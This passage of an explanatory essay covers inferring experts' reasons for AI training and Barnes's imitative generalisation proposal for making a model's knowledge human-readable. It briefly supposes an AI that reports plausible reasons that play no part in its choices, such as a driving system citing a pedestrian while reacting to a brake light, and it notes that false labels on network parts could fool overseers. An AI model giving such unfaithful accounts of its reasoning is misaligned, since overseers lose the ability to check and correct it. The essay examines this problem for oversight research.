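The paraphrases alone produced most of the improvement over the original pages, so adding thoughts accounts for only about six percentage points. Some of the gain may also come from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge of mathematics. Ruan and colleagues therefore had the model infer thoughts for itself after a little initial help. It generated several candidates for each passage, favored those that best accounted for the text, trained on the result and repeated the process. The model improved over at least three rounds, so a stronger teacher can't explain all of the benefit.

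None of these results shows that the inferred thoughts resemble what the writers had in mind. The method favours thoughts that make the text likely, and very different thoughts can make the same text likely. In one example from the paper, the problem is to find the greater of two consecutive squares that differ by 35. In the solution, the squares are n² and (n + 1)², so n is 17 and the answer is 324. A mathematician might instead remember that consecutive squares differ by the sum of their roots, and see at once that 35 is 17 + 18. Someone who had only her answer could not tell which method she had used.

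Yuan (2026) argues in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* that two professionals can act alike while reasoning differently, for example because they strike different balances between efficiency and craftsmanship. In the model Yuan proposes, experts turn conflicts between such goals into stable priorities. The framework is conceptual, and the paper does not provide a method for inferring a particular expert's priorities from their actions.

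It often doesn't matter whether an AI's reasons match the expert's. A student who solves the problem by algebra still gets the right answer, and an AI that learns Go from invented reasons may play well. The difference matters when two reasons support the same choice in the recorded cases but different choices in new ones. If an expert's stone both breaks a ladder and protects a corner, an AI might infer the wrong purpose and misplace its stone in a game where the two purposes call for different moves. Inferred reasons also tend to be clean and complete, so an overseer may find even false ones more convincing than the expert's own halting account.

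### What a reader of the reasons cannot check

An overseer can tell from a vague reason such as "good shape" that something is missing, but not from a plausible reason that plays no part in the choice. A driving system might write "slowing for the pedestrian" while actually responding to the brake light. Its reasons would look excellent in the recordings, and the overseer would approve them.

One proposal tries to avoid this by putting everything a model has learned into a form that people can read and use. Beth Barnes, who developed it with Christiano at OpenAI, describes it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. In her example, every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs stands on snow. An ordinary network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of the picture mean "husky" and then fail to recognise huskies on grass.

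Imitative generalisation instead searches for written instructions, z, that score highly on the following measure:

score(z) = log prior(z) + Σ log P(label | image, z)

The first term is how plausible a person finds the instructions, and the second is how well a person who followed them would label the photographs. In practice, models trained to imitate people's judgements would supply both. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom" may fit the photographs equally well. If a person considers the description of the dog a thousand times more plausible, its score is higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label new photographs, and another model learns to imitate their labels.

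This would deal with causal confusion, because a person would reject the snow rule on reading it. But it works only if the knowledge fits into the instructions, and Barnes doubts that it always will. She points out that teaching someone to recognise breeds from examples is probably much easier than explaining the differences, and that people who look for features described in words may do worse than people who rely on unconscious pattern recognition. Writing down everything a vision model has learned about images would take an extremely long text. The developer would then have to choose between readable instructions that omit some of the skill and a network that has the skill but nobody can fully check.

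Barnes suggests a compromise in which z is a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, so some of the knowledge stays in the network. She imagines a blind person who has to label the photographs. That person would have to calculate the edges of objects pixel by pixel if they had only text, but they could combine the outputs of network parts labelled, for example, "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat" without knowing how each part works.

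The notes have to be true, but a false one can fit the training photographs perfectly. For example, a part that detects snow could be labelled "husky". Barnes hopes people would notice that ears, tail and coat had no effect on the part and judge the note implausible. She presents the scheme as a research proposal with serious open questions, including whether any set of notes would let a person understand a network well enough. Some parts may also respond to patterns that no human language has a word for, as parts of a Go network might when it evaluates good shape. An overseer could still test such a part by changing the position and watching what the network does, but could not check it by reading a note.
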